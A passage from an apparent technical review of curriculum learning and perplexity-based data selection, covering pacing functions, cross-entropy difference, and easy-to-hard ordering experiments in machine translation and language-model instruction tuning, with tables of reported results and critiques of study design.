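In another experiment, closer to language modelling, a network learned to rank the next word in Wikipedia text. It trained first on passages made up only of the 5,000 most frequent words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 words on each pass until it reached 20,000. At the end, the correct word typically ranked about 16th of 20,000, compared with 17th without the curriculum, a small but statistically significant difference. The curriculum did not speed up early learning, as the model trained with it was behind for roughly the first billion updates.

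A third result is that a linear classifier trained only on easy examples had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.1% for one trained on all the examples. The hard examples were points on the wrong side of the ideal boundary, so leaving them out removed noise and did not test the effect of order.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged they set the pace of their curricula "arbitrarily". They suggested that a learner should ideally work near the frontier of its abilities, on examples that are neither too easy nor too hard. This is an early form of the argument for mid-range examples.

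### Pacing in numbers

A curriculum therefore needs a difficulty score, which sorts the examples, and a pacing rule, which decides when the model may see the harder ones. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a simple pacing rule. They call the share of the sorted dataset that the model may use at step $t$ its competence, $c(t)$. At every step, the software draws a random batch from that share. They tested a linear and a square-root version:

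$$c_{\text{linear}}(t)=c_0+(1-c_0)\,\frac{t}{T}\qquad c_{\text{sqrt}}(t)=\sqrt{c_0^2+(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}}$$

Here $c_0$ is the starting share, and $T$ is the step from which the share is 1 and the whole dataset is available. The table gives the values for one of their settings, English to Vietnamese, with 133,000 sentence pairs, $c_0 = 0.01$ and $T = 20{,}000$.

| Step | Linear: share available | Sentence pairs | Square root: share available | Sentence pairs |
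|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,330 | 1% | 1,330 |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 7,900 | 22.4% | 29,800 |
| 5,000 | 25.8% | 34,200 | 50.0% | 66,500 |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 67,200 | 70.7% | 94,000 |
| 15,000 | 75.3% | 100,100 | 86.6% | 115,200 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 133,000 | 100% | 133,000 |

The square-root rule follows from adding examples at a rate inversely proportional to the share of the data already in use. As the pool grows, the model sees each example less often, so it needs more time to learn from each new set of harder ones. The square-root rule beat the linear one in all six Transformer comparisons.

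Platanios and colleagues set $T$ to the step at which a model trained without a curriculum reached about 90% of its final score. Finding that step requires an ordinary training run, which their figures for time saved do not include. A fixed function may also suit some datasets poorly. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) argues that models with little training data improve slowly at first, and instead adjusts the pace to the model's performance on a development set.

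### Cross-entropy difference

Translation researchers were selecting data by perplexity before they ordered it. The method they used most comes from Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. They wanted a language model for one domain, debates in the European Parliament, and had a much larger collection of news text. Earlier researchers had kept the sentences with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on the target domain. Moore and Lewis subtracted a second loss:

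$$\text{score}(s) = H_I(s) - H_N(s)$$

$H_I(s)$ is the average loss per word of sentence $s$ under a model trained on the target domain $I$, and $H_N(s)$ is its loss under a model trained on a random sample of the general collection $N$. They kept the sentences with the lowest scores.

An invented example shows why the subtraction helps. "He said it was true" has a loss of 3.8 under the parliamentary model and 3.0 under the news model. "The Commission will table an amendment" has losses of 4.0 and 6.5. Ranking by perplexity under the parliamentary model alone would put the first sentence ahead, though it is easy for any model of English. Subtracting the news loss gives +0.8 and −2.5, so Moore and Lewis would choose the sentence about the amendment.

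The exponential of this score is one perplexity divided by another, like the 2024 version of Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). IFD compares one model's predictions with and without an instruction, while Moore and Lewis compared two models on the same sentence. Both formulas remove some of the text's own unpredictability. But IFD keeps high-scoring responses, which the instruction does little to make more predictable, while cross-entropy difference keeps low-scoring sentences, which the target-domain model predicts well compared with the other model.

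Moore and Lewis justified the score with Bayes' rule. Suppose the general collection contains a hidden portion $N_I$ that looks just like the target domain. The probability that sentence $s$ belongs to it is

$$P(N_I\mid s,N)=\frac{P(s\mid I)\,P(N_I\mid N)}{P(s\mid N)}$$

The term $P(N_I\mid N)$ is the same for every sentence, so sentences can be ranked by $P(s\mid I)/P(s\mid N)$ alone. The score is the negative logarithm of that ratio, divided by the sentence's length. Without the division by length, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with sentence length, so keeping the lowest scores favoured very short sentences and did not significantly improve on random selection.

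Training on selected text gave a better language model than training on all the available news. A model trained on all 3.4 billion tokens of news had a perplexity of 135 on parliamentary text. This fell to 124 when the model was trained on the 36% of the news selected by perplexity under the target-domain model, and to 101 when it was trained on less than 7%, selected by cross-entropy difference. Training on random subsets always gave a worse model than training on all the news. Because the models were also evaluated by perplexity, the experiment did not show whether the selected text would improve translations.

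Axelrod, He and Gao (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*, tested that on Chinese-to-English translation of travel conversations. They had 30,000 sentence pairs from the domain and 12 million general ones. They also added up the score on both sides of each pair:

$$[H_{I,\text{src}}(s)-H_{N,\text{src}}(s)]+[H_{I,\text{tgt}}(s)-H_{N,\text{tgt}}(s)]$$

The table gives BLEU scores. BLEU, the standard translation measure, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. A system trained on all 12 million pairs scored 40.51.

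| Score used to choose pairs | 35,000 pairs | 70,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under the target-domain model, Chinese side only | 40.66 | 42.19 | 41.65 |
| Cross-entropy difference, Chinese side only | 40.08 | 39.07 | 40.17 |
| Cross-entropy difference, both sides | 42.31 | 42.29 | 42.22 |

Training on about 1% of the data or less beat training on the whole collection by 1.8 points when the selection scored both sides of each sentence pair. The one-sided difference, Moore and Lewis's formula, never beat the full data and did worse than the simpler loss. The test set had only 504 sentences, though. On the development set, the two-sided method at its best only matched the full data (42.64 against 42.62), and it trailed by 3 points with 35,000 pairs. Axelrod and colleagues also found that the selected sentences weren't really from the target domain. A language model trained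 on them had a perplexity of at least 77 on travel conversations, against 37 for one trained on actual travel data.

### Narrowing the data during training

These systems were phrase-based, which means that they assembled translations from stored phrase pairs. Neural translation proved less tolerant of small training sets. When van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz (2017), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the selection for German to English, fixed subsets that helped a phrase-based system mostly failed to help a neural one. They therefore let the subset change between passes over the data. In "gradual fine-tuning", the model starts with a broad selection and ends with only the most relevant sentence pairs. The number of pairs used in pass $i$ is

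$$n(i)=\alpha\,|G|\,\beta^{\lfloor (i-1)/\eta\rfloor}$$

where $|G|$ is the size of the full collection, $\alpha$ the starting share, $\beta$ the share kept at each reduction and $\eta$ the number of passes between reductions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\eta = 2$, the first two passes use the top half of the 4.3 million pairs, the next two use 35%, and the last two of the 16 passes use 4.1%, or about 177,000 pairs. Over the whole run, the model sees about a fifth as much data as in 16 full passes.

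The researchers ranked pairs by two-sided cross-entropy difference and tested on four domains. The random rows use the same amounts of data, ranked randomly.

| Training data | Medical | Film dialogue | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 16 passes | 34.8 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Top 20%, fixed | 34.5 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 21.9 |
| Gradual fine-tuning | 36.1 | 21.0 | 29.1 | 24.5 |
| Random 20%, fixed | 25.3 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 18.2 |
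| Gradual fine-tuning, random ranking | 29.2 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 21.3 |

Gradual fine-tuning beat training on the full data by 1.3 to 3.1 BLEU points on three domains and lost by 2.2 on news, which none of the training text covered. Training took 19 to 21 hours instead of 106, although scoring the data with neural language models added 5 to 6 hours. The schedule helped even when the ranking was random, by 1.7 to 3.9 points over a fixed random subset, probably because the model saw more distinct sentences. The ranking itself added more, 3.2 to 6.9 points.

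Some of the benefit came from the learning rate, the size of each training step. The software halved the rate after each pass from the fifth onwards, so using less data in successive passes made it fall after fewer updates. When van der Wees and colleagues instead reduced the rate after a fixed number of updates, scores dropped by 1.1 to 2.0 points. With a constant learning rate, scores changed little or improved.

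Gradual fine-tuning shrinks the training set as training proceeds, which is the opposite of Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum. It resembles the usual way of adapting a translation model, which is to train it on all the data and then for a few more passes on the target domain. The usual method scored somewhat higher on the three domains that had their own training data, but it needed slightly more compute than full training.

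Changing the data over time also gave better results in Wang, Caswell and Chelba's (2019) *Dynamically Composing Domain-Data Selection with Clean-Data Selection by "Co-Curricular Learning"*, which gradually focused training on sentences that were both relevant and clean. On web data, their model scored 37.9 and 35.6 on two test sets, compared with 36.8 and 34.6 for fine-tuning on a fixed top 10%. On cleaner data, its leads were only 0.7 and 0.1.

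### A hundred curricula

None of these experiments compared easy-to-hard with other orders. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Exploration of Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, did so on 151,627 German-English pairs from TED talks. They tried ten difficulty scores. Nine used sentence length or word frequency, on the German side, the English side or both. The tenth was the probability that a smaller translation model assigned to its own best translation, a measure of its confidence. For each score they split the data into five groups by difficulty and tried five schedules:

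- easy groups first, adding harder ones;
- hard groups first, adding easier ones;
- easy first, with an extra copy of the hardest group once all groups are in use;
- easy first, then repeatedly removing the easiest groups and putting them back;
- easy first, always visiting the groups in order of difficulty instead of shuffling them.

They ran each combination at two learning rates, for 100 curricula in all. Only 20 finished training sooner than the baseline without losing more than 0.5 BLEU points, and 47 took longer. Starting with the easy groups produced five of the 20 successes, and starting with the hard ones produced four. Visiting the groups in a fixed order also produced five, adding an extra copy of the hardest group produced four, and removing easy groups produced two.

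Results varied more with the choice of difficulty score than with the choice of schedule. Word frequency succeeded in 16 of 60 attempts, model confidence in 3 of 10 and sentence length in 1 of 30. Model confidence, the only score close to perplexity, was therefore not clearly better than word frequency, and it required training another model first. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so with this many attempts some of the successes are probably due to chance. In a separate test of how often to add a new group, training time varied between 56,000 and 108,000 batches with no clear trend, while the final BLEU score hardly changed.

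An earlier result also went against easy-first ordering. Platanios and colleagues note that in 2016 Dakun Zhang and co-workers improved BLEU scores by training on only the hardest 80% of their examples, though this did not speed up training.

### Length and word rarity as difficulty

Platanios and colleagues used sentence length and word rarity to sort their examples. A sentence's rarity is

$$d(s) = -\sum_{k}\ln \hat p(w_k)$$

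where $\hat p(w_k)$ is the frequency of word $w_k$ in the training text. This is the total loss of the sentence under a model that knows only how common each word is. Dividing it by the number of words and taking the exponential would give a crude perplexity. Without that division, long sentences score as hard, which may be why length and rarity gave similar results.

Their best curriculum combined rarity with square-root pacing. The table compares its BLEU scores with those of two Transformers trained without a curriculum. The weaker one used a constant learning rate, and the stronger one used the usual schedule, which raises the learning rate slowly and then lowers it.

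| Languages | Sentence pairs | Baseline, constant learning rate | Baseline, usual schedule | Best curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 28.06 | 29.77 | 29.81 |
| French to English | 224,000 | 34.05 | 34.88 | 35.83 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | – | 27.95 | 30.16 |

The curriculum gained 1.75 points on Vietnamese against the weaker baseline but only 0.04 against the stronger one. For Vietnamese, it seems mostly to have replaced the learning-rate schedule, which Platanios and colleagues present as an advantage because such schedules need tuning. Recurrent networks, an older design that is easier to train, gained less, between 0.1 and 1.0 points.

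The reported saving of up to 70% in the training time needed to reach a baseline's score comes from the Vietnamese experiments. That baseline must have been the weaker one, which scored 28.06, because the paper gives times for all four curricula and three of them never reached the stronger baseline's 29.77. On English to German, where the baseline used the usual schedule, the saving was 45%.

### Language-model loss as difficulty

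Platanios and colleagues suggested that a pretrained language model might measure difficulty better than word counts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, the closest work in translation to a perplexity curriculum. They score each sentence pair by adding the losses of the source and target sentences under language models. These are direct losses, since each sentence is scored without the other, so a fluent sentence paired with a fluent but unrelated translation would count as easy.

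They also changed the pacing. Training starts with the easiest of four groups of examples, and the next group is added when the translation model stops becoming more certain. To measure certainty after each training pass, they run 1,000 examples through the model ten times with random neurons switched off and compute how much its probabilities vary.

Because they tested both changes separately, their English-to-German results show how much each contributed. The baseline without a curriculum scored 32.76.

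| Difficulty score | Square-root pacing | Pacing by model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 32.80 | 33.23 |
| Word rarity | 32.84 | 33.39 |
| Language-model loss, source sentence | 33.03 | 33.64 |
| Language-model loss, target sentence | 33.09 | 33.69 |
| Language-model loss, both | 33.15 | 33.85 |

Replacing word rarity with language-model loss as the difficulty score added 0.31 points under square-root pacing and 0.46 under the new pacing. Changing the pacing added 0.55 points with word rarity and 0.70 with language-model loss. The pacing, which sets when harder examples are added, therefore mattered somewhat more than the difficulty score, although language-model loss, the perplexity-like score, was the best simple score under both pacing rules. Scoring with BERT, a model pretrained on far more text, raised the final result only to 33.93.

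The full method improved on the baseline by 1.09 points for English to German, 0.74 for English to Vietnamese and 0.85 for Chinese to English. It reached the German baseline's best score after 65,000 steps instead of 140,000, a 54% reduction. In preliminary experiments, a hard-to-easy order gave no improvement.

Zhou and colleagues also reimplemented the curricula of Platanios and colleagues, and most of the benefit disappeared. Across the three language pairs, the sentence-length curriculum changed BLEU by −0.18 to +0.04 and the word-rarity curriculum by +0.08 to +0.12, compared with the 2.2 points originally reported for German. Their baseline was stronger, at 32.76 against 27.95. They also used batches of about 33,000 tokens instead of 5,120, which makes training steadier and, they suggest, leaves less for a curriculum to improve. The word-rarity curriculum still reduced training steps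 by 30%.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, got better results on Chinese to English with a different measure, based on the length of the vectors that represent a sentence's words. Their model scored 25.25 and trained 3.3 times as fast as the baseline. In the same tests, the curriculum of Platanios and colleagues scored 24.30, almost exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured, and trained 2.5 times as fast as the baseline.

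### Fine-tuning on the middle of the range

The translation experiment most like instruction tuning has a separate fine-tuning stage. In *Data Selection Curriculum for Neural Machine Translation*, Mohiuddin, Koehn and colleagues (2022) trained a model on all their data for 20,000 or 50,000 updates, then fine-tuned it on at most 40% of the relevant data. They tested both directions between English and each of six languages (German, Hungarian, Estonian, Hausa, Tamil and Malay).

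One of their rules scores each pair by the average probability that the model being trained gives to the words of the reference translation. It discards the easiest 30% and the hardest 30%, and rescores all pairs before each pass. This is mid-range selection with a score close to conditional perplexity, except that it averages probabilities instead of their logarithms. They compared it with three fixed rankings: cross-entropy difference, the similarity of the two sentences' vectors under the multilingual model LASER, and dual cross-entropy, which favours pairs that translation models in both directions predict well and about equally well.

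The table gives the average change in BLEU, calculated from their individual scores, against a model that simply continued training on everything.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Hausa, Tamil and Malay | German, Hungarian and Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| All the relevant data | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Middle 40% by the model's own predictions | +0.43 | +0.17 |
| Best 40% by cross-entropy difference | +0.22 | −0.05 |
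| Best 40% by dual cross-entropy | +0.23 | +0.50 |
| Best 40% by LASER similarity | +0.55 | +0.42 |

All the averages are small, and the headline gain of 2.2 points comes from LASER on one direction, Hausa to English. The paper's averages for the larger languages are higher, between 0.7 and 1.4, because they leave out the directions that got worse. For Hungarian to English and Estonian to English, every rule did worse than continued training.

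The middle 40% beat fine-tuning on all the relevant data in both groups, without any outside scoring model. There was no random 40% for comparison, so it is unclear whether the gain came from choosing the middle band or from using less data. The curricula needed about half as many updates as the baseline on average, not counting the compute used for scoring.

Filtering helped more on noisy data. On 10 million German-English pairs from ParaCrawl, a collection of automatically matched web pages, fine-tuning on everything raised the German-to-English score from 40.0 to 41.6. Fine-tuning on the middle 40% raised it to 41.9, and selecting data by dual cross-entropy raised it to 44.4. From English to German, only dual cross-entropy selection did better than continued training, by 0.5 points.

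### Faster training and better translations

The table lists the ordering studies that report both BLEU and training time. BLEU changes are measured against each study's strongest baseline trained on the full data.

| Study | Languages | Difficulty score | Change in BLEU | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wees and colleagues | German to English | Cross-entropy difference | −2.2 to +3.1 | About 80% |
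| Zhang and colleagues (2018), best 20 of 100 | German to English | Mostly word frequency | −0.5 to +1.6 | 1–46% |
| Platanios and colleagues | Three pairs | Word rarity | 0.0 to +2.2 | 45–69% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three pairs | Language-model loss | +0.7 to +1.1 | 54% (German) |
| Mohiuddin and colleagues, middle 40% | 12 directions | Model's own predictions | −1.3 to +1.2 | About 50% |

The evidence for faster training is more consistent than the evidence for better final models, but the reported savings aren't comparable across studies. Platanios et al. and Zhou et al. measured the time to reach the baseline's score, which a model that ends up better will usually pass early, even if it then trains for just as long. The savings in van der Wees et al. come from processing fewer sentences, and training on any smaller subset would also do this.

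*Curriculum Learning for Natural Answer Generation* (Cao Liu and colleagues, 2018) also applied a curriculum to generating answers to questions. Zhou and colleagues cite this among the tasks where an easy-to-hard order helped.

A curriculum may help less when the model is already pretrained. A translation model that starts from random weights can't yet form a sentence in either language, so a long sentence full of rare words may teach it little. Curricula for instruction tuning now start with a pretrained language model, which is past that stage. The starting point made a large difference in Mohiuddin and colleagues' experiments. A partly trained Tamil-to-English model scored 15.8 after fine-tuning on the 10% of sentence pairs with the highest LASER similarity, while a model trained from random weights on the same pairs scored 1.6.

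## Ordering experiments in instruction tuning

Curricula often shortened training for translation models, most of which started from random weights. Experiments on pretrained language models have had mixed results, and the best-controlled one on real data found no advantage in ordering examples from easy to hard.

The first experiments found that training from easy to hard helped. Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, generated instruction data for subjects taught from middle school to graduate school and trained from the simplest material to the most advanced. Training in this order raised scores by 4.76 points on TruthfulQA and 2.98 on MMLU compared with random shuffling. *A Preliminary Study of the Intrinsic Relationship between Complexity and Alignment* (2023) describes a test with three versions of an instruction set, each more complex than the last.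 Easy-to-hard training beat both mixed and hard-to-easy training, but training only on the hardest version did slightly better.

### Ten scores in both directions

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned three base models on the same 20,000 maths problems for three passes and changed only the order. They tested ten difficulty scores from five families:

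- problem difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps or the share of attempts that the model gets right;
- surprisal, measured by perplexity;
- confidence margin, the gap between the model's two most likely tokens;
- predictive uncertainty, measured by entropy;
- decision variability, which is highest for problems the model solves about half the time.

Unlike the scores in most selection studies, theirs is the average perplexity of 20 answers that the model itself generates for each problem. A problem therefore counts as hard when the model assigns low probability to its own answers, and the wording of the training answer has no effect on the score.

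For the sequence-level perplexity score, the table gives mean accuracy over five maths benchmarks, calculated from the individual results. In the grouped versions, Jia and colleagues split the data into three tiers by perplexity and shuffled the examples within each tier.

| Model | Shuffled | Low to high perplexity | High to low | Low to high, grouped | High to low, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
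| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.7 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 44.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 52.5 | 48.4 | 52.9 | 49.5 |

Gemma and Llama scored about 2 points higher when they started with low-perplexity problems than with shuffled data, and Mistral did better when it started with high-perplexity ones. The grouped runs repeated this pattern, which suggests that the difference between models is real. A developer therefore could not have known in advance which order to choose. Averaged over the three models, the two grouped orders scored almost the same, 49.1 and 48.9.

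Some individual results changed much more. Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.9% when the problems with the most reasoning steps came first in training. Its accuracy on problems similar to the training problems fell from 59.6% to 51.0% when the highest-perplexity problems came first.

These effects are hard to interpret because all the orders are compared with the same set of shuffled results, with no spread reported across seeds. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, 18 of the 20 orders beat Mistral's shuffled score of 68.6%, including orders that are the reverse of each other. On MATH, none of the 20 beat its shuffled score of 18.8%. If the shuffled model scored low by chance on ASDiv and high by chance on MATH, this pattern would result. Each benchmark had only 512 problems, so sampling alone gives a score near 60% a standard error of about 2 points.

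Jia and colleagues conclude that no order is best in every case, and their data support this. Their more specific rules are less convincing because they conflict. In the introduction, they say that easy-to-hard order suits strong models on simple tasks, while hard-to-easy order suits weaker models or harder tasks. When they discuss problem difficulty, they say that hard-to-easy order suits the simpler benchmarks and easy-to-hard order the harder ones. Their labels are also confusing, because the "reverse" order for confidence margin starts with the problems the model is most confident about, which are presumably the easiest.

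### Why a ranking goes stale

Jia and colleagues fixed every ranking before training began. Seven of their ten scores came from the base model and three from a larger maths model. A model's loss on an example changes as it learns from other examples, so a ranking computed once can soon be wrong. Suppose a base model has a loss of 1.2 on arithmetic problems, 1.0 on coding tasks and 0.8 on chat. After training on a few hundred arithmetic problems, its losses might be 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Arithmetic would have gone from the hardest group to the easiest, but a fixed easy-to-hard curriculum would still leave the remaining arithmetic problems until last.

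Current loss may also be the wrong measure for re-scoring data during training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) summarises a theoretical result by Weinshall and co-workers for linear regression and two-class classification. Training converges more slowly on examples that have a high loss under the best possible model, but faster on examples that have a high loss under the current model. The ideal next example is therefore one that the model gets wrong now but could get right. Perplexity under the current model doesn't identify such examples because it doesn't separate learnable loss from entropy.

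Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning*, built a curriculum that updates itself. (This is a different team from the one that introduced IFD.) Their method, CAMPUS, works as follows:

1. Sort the whole dataset four times: by length, by variety of vocabulary, by the model's loss, and by a score from a small network trained to judge difficulty for the current model.
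2. Take the next slice of each list and compute its perplexity under the current model.
3. Train on the slice with the lowest perplexity.
4. If that slice came from the list for loss or for the learned score, re-sort the rest of that list with the updated model, and return to the second step.

The training data mixed GSM8K, coding instructions and ShareGPT conversations. Scores are averaged over GSM8K, HumanEval and MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. The table gives results for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama.

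| Order of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 35.32 |
| By length | 35.12 |
| By vocabulary | 35.51 |
| By loss, re-sorted during training | 35.21 |
| By learned score, re-sorted during training | 36.82 |
| All four lists, lowest perplexity next (CAMPUS) | 36.87 |
| All four lists, highest perplexity next | 35.05 |
| All four lists, next slice at random | 34.81 |

CAMPUS beat shuffling by 1.6 points, and the learned score alone did nearly as well. Ordering by loss, the single score closest to perplexity, did no better than shuffling, even with re-sorting. This result doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, because the experiment used total loss, which depends heavily on length, and ordering by length gave almost the same result.

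The gains varied with the model. The 33-billion-parameter Llama's average rose from 40.95 to 48.37, but two of the three smaller BLOOMZ models did worse than shuffling on GSM8K. The 7% improvement that Li and colleagues emphasise is a relative gain over two older curricula, one of which had done worse than shuffling. They say they averaged three runs, but most of their HumanEval scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164, as single runs would produce.

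It is also unclear why the learned score works. To train the scoring network, Li and colleagues split the data at random, fine-tuned the model on one part, and labelled that part easy and the next part hard. A random split contains no information about difficulty, so the network mainly learns to detect what the model has already seen. Training the network took 41 hours and training the 7-billion-parameter model took another 54. The total of 95 hours is about twice the 47 hours that ordinary shuffled training took.

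They also combined CAMPUS with selection by Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, using CAMPUS to order an IFD-selected subset raised the average score from 35.73 to 36.69, about the same as shuffled training on all the data (36.49). The experiment used IFD only to choose the examples, so it doesn't test IFD as an ordering score.

### Difficulty measured with several models

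Comparing a weak model's predictions with a strong model's helps distinguish hard problems from unpredictable text, because a stronger model will predict a learnable example better but won't be any better at predicting a randomly chosen name.

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, sort problems by which models solve them instead of by probabilities. They line up models from weakest to strongest, such as Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A problem belongs to the 7-billion level if the two smaller models fail on it and the other three solve it. They discard problems that break the pattern, such as one that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves and the 14-billion-parameter one doesn't. The smallest model then trains on the 1.5-billion level, then the 7-billion level, and so on. They also tried a series of checkpoints from one training run, and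 a series made by giving one model more and more worked examples in its prompt.

On GSM8K, averaged over five seeds, easy-to-hard order generally beat random order, hard-to-easy order and ordinary training on random GSM8K problems. With one series of checkpoints, it only matched ordinary training. The runs were short, at most 15 steps with 32 or 64 problems each, and the advantage narrowed with more steps in some settings. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a model improves at first, and a full fine-tuning run could give different results.

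The comparison with random order also changes how much training each difficulty level gets. In the experiment with the Qwen family, the four levels contain 2,181, 2,113, 693 and 255 problems. The curriculum trains for equal time on each level, so a quarter of its training goes to the hardest one, whereas a random draw would give that level about 5%. The hard-to-easy run has the same equal shares, so it is a better comparison for the easy-to-hard run, which outperformed both the random and hard-to-easy runs.

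Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Curriculum*, apply a similar idea to pretraining and keep perplexity as the measure. They score each text with a weak and a strong reference model and compute the perplexity difference:

$$\text{PD} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{weak}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{strong}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{weak}}} = 1-e^{-(\ell_{\text{weak}}-\ell_{\text{strong}})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token. The right-hand form follows from the definition of perplexity and depends only on the drop in loss. A text whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 scores 0.39, the same as one whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Unpredictability that neither model can remove cancels out, much as it does in reducible holdout loss.

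Zhang and colleagues split the data into halves with low and high perplexity difference and mixed both into every batch, increasing the share of the high half along an S-shaped curve. Each text still appears as many times as in random order. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 54.7, compared with 53.5 for random order. The same schedule with plain perplexity gave 53.2, and its reverse gave 53.9. Sorting all the data strictly by perplexity was far worse, at 46.0 and 46.3 for the two directions. They attribute this to strict sorting making batches too uniform. In the extreme case, duplicate texts would all land in the same batch.

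With a curriculum, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 4.1 points higher on average than with random ordering, and its MMLU accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.8%. The random-order model was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the curriculum may mainly have helped the model start doing the task earlier in training. The study adds a better difficulty score and a warning against fully sorting the data, but its results may not carry over from pretraining to instruction tuning.

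### Separating timing from dose

A curriculum usually changes how often the model sees each kind of example as well as when it sees them. Suppose a run has three equal stages. The first uses only easy examples, the second adds mid-range ones, and the third adds hard ones, with equal proportions of each kind within each stage. Over the whole run, 61% of the examples are easy, 28% are mid-range and 11% are hard. If this run beats a shuffled one with a third of each, the cause could be the order or the extra easy examples. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) makes the related point that training on a growing subset differs from ordinary training even when the examples join the subset in random order.

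Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, separate the two effects. They divide the data into difficulty levels and describe a curriculum by $P^k_\ell$, the probability of drawing from level $\ell$ at step $k$. The control uses one fixed mixture throughout, equal to the curriculum's average over its $T$ steps:

$$\bar P_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}P^k_\ell$$

In the three-stage example, this control would draw 61% easy, 28% mid-range and 11% hard examples throughout training. Any remaining difference between the control and the curriculum must come from timing. Another control runs the same curriculum in reverse, which also keeps the totals equal.

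Their main curriculum follows a Wasserstein path, which shifts probability through neighbouring difficulty levels. Halfway from easy examples to hard ones, it draws mostly mid-range examples, whereas a simple blend of the two ends would draw mostly easy and hard ones.

On 12 synthetic tasks, with 33 ways of varying difficulty and ten seeds each, training from easy to hard beat the reverse order on the hardest level in 92 of 99 comparisons. A matched fixed mixture did not achieve the same gains on hard examples. The benefit was mostly limited to hard problems, and overall accuracy barely changed. Most of the models were small and started from random weights.

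The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real questions from ARC, StrategyQA and the science and maths parts of MMLU. They defined difficulty by human ratings, school grade, length and number of reasoning steps. The table gives average accuracy at the medium training budget, where "fixed mixture" means equal shares of each difficulty level throughout training.

| Models | Fixed mixture, all levels | Easy to hard, all levels | Fixed mixture, hardest level | Easy to hard, hardest level |
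|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks, mostly from random weights | 79.2 | 79.7 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 63.4 | 62.7 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 39.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.6 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 65.7 |

The fixed mixture had the best overall average for every pretrained model at every budget, beating the Wasserstein path by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On the hard questions, the easy-to-hard path never beat both the exposure-matched mixture and the reversed path. These averages come from three seeds and 12 combinations of benchmark and difficulty measure, which makes this the strongest null result for ordering in fine-tuning.

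Shin and Alvarez-Melis then tested whether pretraining was the cause. They pretrained a small model on some of the synthetic tasks for three different lengths of time and repeated the ordering experiments. From the shortest pretraining to the longest, the easy-to-hard path's lead over its reverse shrank from 13.5 points to 2.3, and its lead over the exposure-matched mixture shrank from 3.9 to 0.2. This was partly because the pretrained models were already close to perfect on the easy levels. The result still supports the suspicion from translation research that curricula matter most for models that have learned little. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found a similar trend with model size. Their curricula made training steadier for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the differences shrank as the models approached a billion.

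Their null result has limits too. None of their difficulty measures was perplexity, and their fine-tuning runs lasted between 16 and 128 steps.

### Transfer between difficulty levels

A curriculum that ends on hard examples may damage what the model learned from the easy ones, and Ding and Ye (2026) link a curriculum's success to this risk in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B with the same budget under three schedules: easy to hard, random, and a mix that took half of each stage's examples from the curriculum and half at random.

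| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (synthetic maths problems) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| KodCode (programming) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Each schedule won one task. To explain why, they ask how much a training step on level $j$ helps level $i$. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the loss on the two levels, a small step along $-g_j$ lowers the loss on level $i$ by an amount proportional to $g_i^{\top}g_j$. Dividing by what a step on level $i$ itself would achieve gives the relative transfer:

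$$\text{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i^{\top}g_j}{g_i^{\top}g_i}$$

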